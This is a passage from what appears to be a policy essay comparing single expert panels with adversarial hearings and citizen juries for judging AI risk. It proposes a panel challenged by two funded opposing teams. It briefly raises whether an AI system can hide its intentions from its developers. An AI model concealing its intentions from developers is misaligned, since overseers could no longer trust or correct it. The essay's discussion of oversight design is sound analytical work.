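| Fairness to minorities | Adversarial hearing, if the minority is one of the sides | Strong on whether people feel fairly treated, weak on whether they are |
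| Resistance to stacked membership | Adversarial hearing, if each side picks its own team | Weak |
| Speed | Depends mostly on how narrow the question is | Weak |
| Cost | Probably the single body | Missing |
| Secrecy | Single body | Weak |
| Use to a non-expert | Adversarial hearing for understanding the dispute, single body for a quick answer | Weak |

To compare accuracy, researchers would have to give expert panels and adversarial hearings the same technical questions and check the answers. The experiments with AI debaters compared debate with a single adviser or with no help, not with a group of experts who correct one another. The aspartame board was probably too worried about tumours, but one case can't show that an ordinary committee would have done better. Organisers could run a proper test without much expense by giving both kinds of group the same forecasting questions about AI,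 chosen to resolve within a year, and checking which group's forecasts were more accurate.

On fairness, people in mock trials in several countries preferred adversarial procedures. A panel member can lose an argument in private and have their dissent left out of the final text, whereas an adversarial hearing puts the losing side's case on the record. But a hearing usually has room for only two sides. Tucker and colleagues object that the UN report covers the harms and inequalities of existing AI systems in much less depth than catastrophic risk. A hearing between people who expect a catastrophe and people who don't would leave out that complaint.

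A single expert body can publish its minority's views. When a 1993 report from the US National Academy of Sciences included separate majority and minority recommendations, a magazine quoted by the law professor Thomas Field took this as proof of loud debates behind closed doors. That reaction suggests that such disagreements rarely reached print.

Anyone who wants a particular answer from a single panel can try to influence the appointments. The UN panel's limit of two members per country prevents one nation from dominating it, but most members could still share the same view of AI risk. Tucker and colleagues note that the report's emphasis on the most advanced AI matches the research interests of some prominent members, though they don't doubt the members' integrity. If each side of a hearing chooses its own team, filling it with partisans achieves little because everyone expects it. An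 organiser can still cheat by appointing only one team, as President Ford's advisers did with Team B, or by choosing biased judges.

The evidence on speed comes from projects of very different sizes. The UN panel covered topics ranging from farming to cyberattacks in three months, partly by postponing outside consultation. According to Bommasani, the International AI Safety Report takes more than a hundred people many months. METR reviewed a single company's report in a few weeks. A hearing can fail to start if one side refuses to take part, as happened in Minnesota.

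Nobody has published the costs needed for a fair comparison. The UN panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund, but doesn't say how much each gave. A hearing probably costs more per question, because the money has to cover two opposing cases as well as judges.

A single body can more easily handle secret evidence, because its members can all sign the same confidentiality agreement and none of them has a case to win. Details of the adversarial Team B exercise leaked to the press within months. America's rival weapons laboratories review one another's secrets, but their staff all have security clearances. But a single body's mistakes are harder to catch when it relies on evidence that outsiders can't see.

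One report with one conclusion is convenient for a busy official, and Medicare acted quickly on the liver transplant statement. An official who expects lobbying from both sides may get more from a list of what the sides agree on and what they still dispute. Debate helped the judges in some of the AI experiments, especially when they could check quotations against a text. However, those judges were volunteers or AI models, and researchers have not yet repeated the test with ministers or legislators.

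### Should citizens be the judges?

In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk proposes reviving the science court with a jury of ordinary citizens, who would hear experts with rival views argue. Kantrowitz wanted scientists to rule on the facts alone. Pamuk thinks expert advice always contains value judgements and uncertain assumptions, so citizens in a democracy should be able to examine it.

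Eugene Garfield made a related argument in 1987, in the essay reprinted with *Can a Science Court Settle Controversies Between Scientists?*. He thought supporters of the science court wrongly assumed that the public couldn't reach a balanced judgement after hearing both sides, and he doubted that the court needed judges.

The strongest objection to using a jury is that jurors can't weigh a risk until they understand it, and they may believe whichever expert speaks better. A jury chosen by lot is also as unelected as a panel of scientists, and a jury in one country would be deciding something about AI that affects people everywhere else. These are good reasons not to ask a jury whether an AI system can hide its intentions from its developers. They are weaker objections to telling a jury what the experts agree and disagree about and then asking how much risk it would accept, because experts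 have no special authority on that question.

### Can any procedure purify the facts?

Jasanoff doubts that a hearing can separate facts from politics, whoever judges it. She argues that scientists reach agreement partly by negotiating which methods and readings of the data to accept, and that their training and employers influence these choices. An opponent can nearly always find an assumption to attack, and an adversarial hearing gives each side a reason to do so. The agreement may therefore break down without leaving a set of pure facts behind.

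Besides aspartame and sulfites, Jasanoff's evidence includes two disputes at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the late 1970s, the agency's scientific advisers criticised the basis for a proposed limit on ozone in the air. The EPA turned to a more sympathetic committee, and opponents sued. In a later review, EPA staff consulted the advisers at least twice and let them discuss questions the agency had previously kept for itself, such as what counts as an adverse health effect. This time the advisers came to support the agency's method of estimating risk. Jasanoff gives some of the credit to negotiation, but acknowledges that the method had also improved.

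The other dispute was about Alar, a chemical that regulates plant growth. EPA staff concluded that it posed a significant cancer risk. An outside panel, acting much like a court, decided that the animal studies behind this conclusion were flawed, so the agency asked the manufacturer for new ones. These apparently confirmed the danger. By then environmentalists suspected the panel of siding with industry. An environmental group published its own risk estimate, based partly on studies the panel had rejected, and the public believed the group. The manufacturer withdrew Alar.

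Jasanoff judges these procedures largely by whether people accepted the result. That is a reasonable test of legitimacy but a poor test of truth, because people can negotiate an agreement that is wrong. If no procedure can produce facts free of politics, a committee can't either, and it may never reveal the assumptions that an opponent would have attacked. *Consensus Development in Biomedicine*, a study of an NIH conference, argues that people can keep "backstage politics" out of science, though not politics altogether. Jasanoff's argument is a good reason not to present a court's verdict as pure fact, but a weaker objection to publishing what each side said.

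### Does staged conflict manufacture doubt?

Defenders of consensus panels have the more practical worry that a company trying to delay regulation can benefit from a hearing even if it loses, as long as the hearing convinces the public that experts are still arguing. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how a few scientists, often with industry support, made the evidence on smoking and climate change look less settled than it was. The climate red teams showed how easily a contest that looks evenly matched can give the public that impression.

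This is a strong argument against holding hearings on well-established facts. But people also become suspicious when they learn that a panel didn't mention its disagreements. Tucker and colleagues argue that climate scientists had to earn trust by being open about how they worked. An organiser can reduce the danger by accepting only challenges that come with evidence and by stating how many panel members support the original claim. The chance of an AI catastrophe isn't settled, so a hearing on it would mostly reveal existing doubt.

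### A panel with a funded opposition

A mixed design could keep the breadth of a single report and add some of the pressure of a hearing. The panel would write its report as usual and number the main statements. Two small teams would then challenge perhaps twenty of them. One team would consist of people who find the report too alarming and the other of people who find it too calm, because a single team would push every correction in the same direction.

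Each challenge would name a statement, give evidence against it and propose better wording. The panel would have a month to accept the new wording, write its own revision, or refuse and explain why. The challengers would then record whether the answer satisfied them. The panel would publish the whole exchange beside the final text, along with the number of its members who supported each disputed statement.

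The UN report contains a suitable example. It states that studies show AI progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. The sceptical team could object to "studies show" by citing the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. The panel could reply that the trial was too small to settle the matter and that newer models are more capable, but it might still change "studies show" to "some studies suggest". The worried team might ask the panel to add that nobody has repeated the trial with the latest models. A minister could read this exchange in two minutes and would understand the evidence much better than from the original sentence.

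The design has no judge, so when the two sides remain deadlocked, the minister has to decide alone. The teams might also attack minor statements that are easy to fault and ignore the important ones. Letting the governments that use the report choose half of the statements to be challenged would help. Somebody other than the panel and the AI companies would have to pay the teams, whether or not their challenges succeeded. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled funding for the UN panel itself, so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular output, and the same arrangement would suit the teams.

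Nobody has put an international AI report through an adversarial hearing. The closest precedent is METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which led the company to correct some of its claims. But METR was challenging one company's account of its own models, which is much narrower than a report on the whole field.

### Who could convene it, and with whose data?

The UN panel could test the idea without a new vote in the General Assembly, because its co-chairs and vice-chairs write its rules. It can publish short briefs on particular subjects as well as its annual report, so it could invite challenges to one brief and see whether they improved it. This would follow Thomas Field's advice to start new procedures with small stakes, though not so small that the test is useless.

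But the panel shouldn't choose its own critics. National academies of science could nominate them from among researchers who have publicly disagreed with its reports. The International AI Safety Report could use the same method. Its secretariat is in Britain until the participating countries agree on a permanent home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Bengio leads both bodies, so it would be better for somebody else to run the exchange.

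Getting evidence from companies would be harder. The United Nations report notes that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess them. It suggests a permanent UN platform where developers, governments and scientists can talk. That might build trust, but companies could take part without sharing their test records.

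Governments have more leverage. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand information from providers of general-purpose models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide, and they stayed off for 18 days. But a government that can obtain a company's records may not want to share them with an international panel. The American government seems especially unlikely to, since President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 made Bommasani wonder whether the panel had a future.

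Until a government agrees to help, access will depend on the companies. A company could let a few members of the panel and of each opposing team read the same records in a secure room under the same confidentiality agreement. The panel would then publish a list of the important evidence it had to leave out, as METR has done. If a company refused, the panel could say so next to every statement that relied on the company's own account, so that readers would know which statements no critic had been able to check. A refusal would be only modest evidence that the records were damaging.
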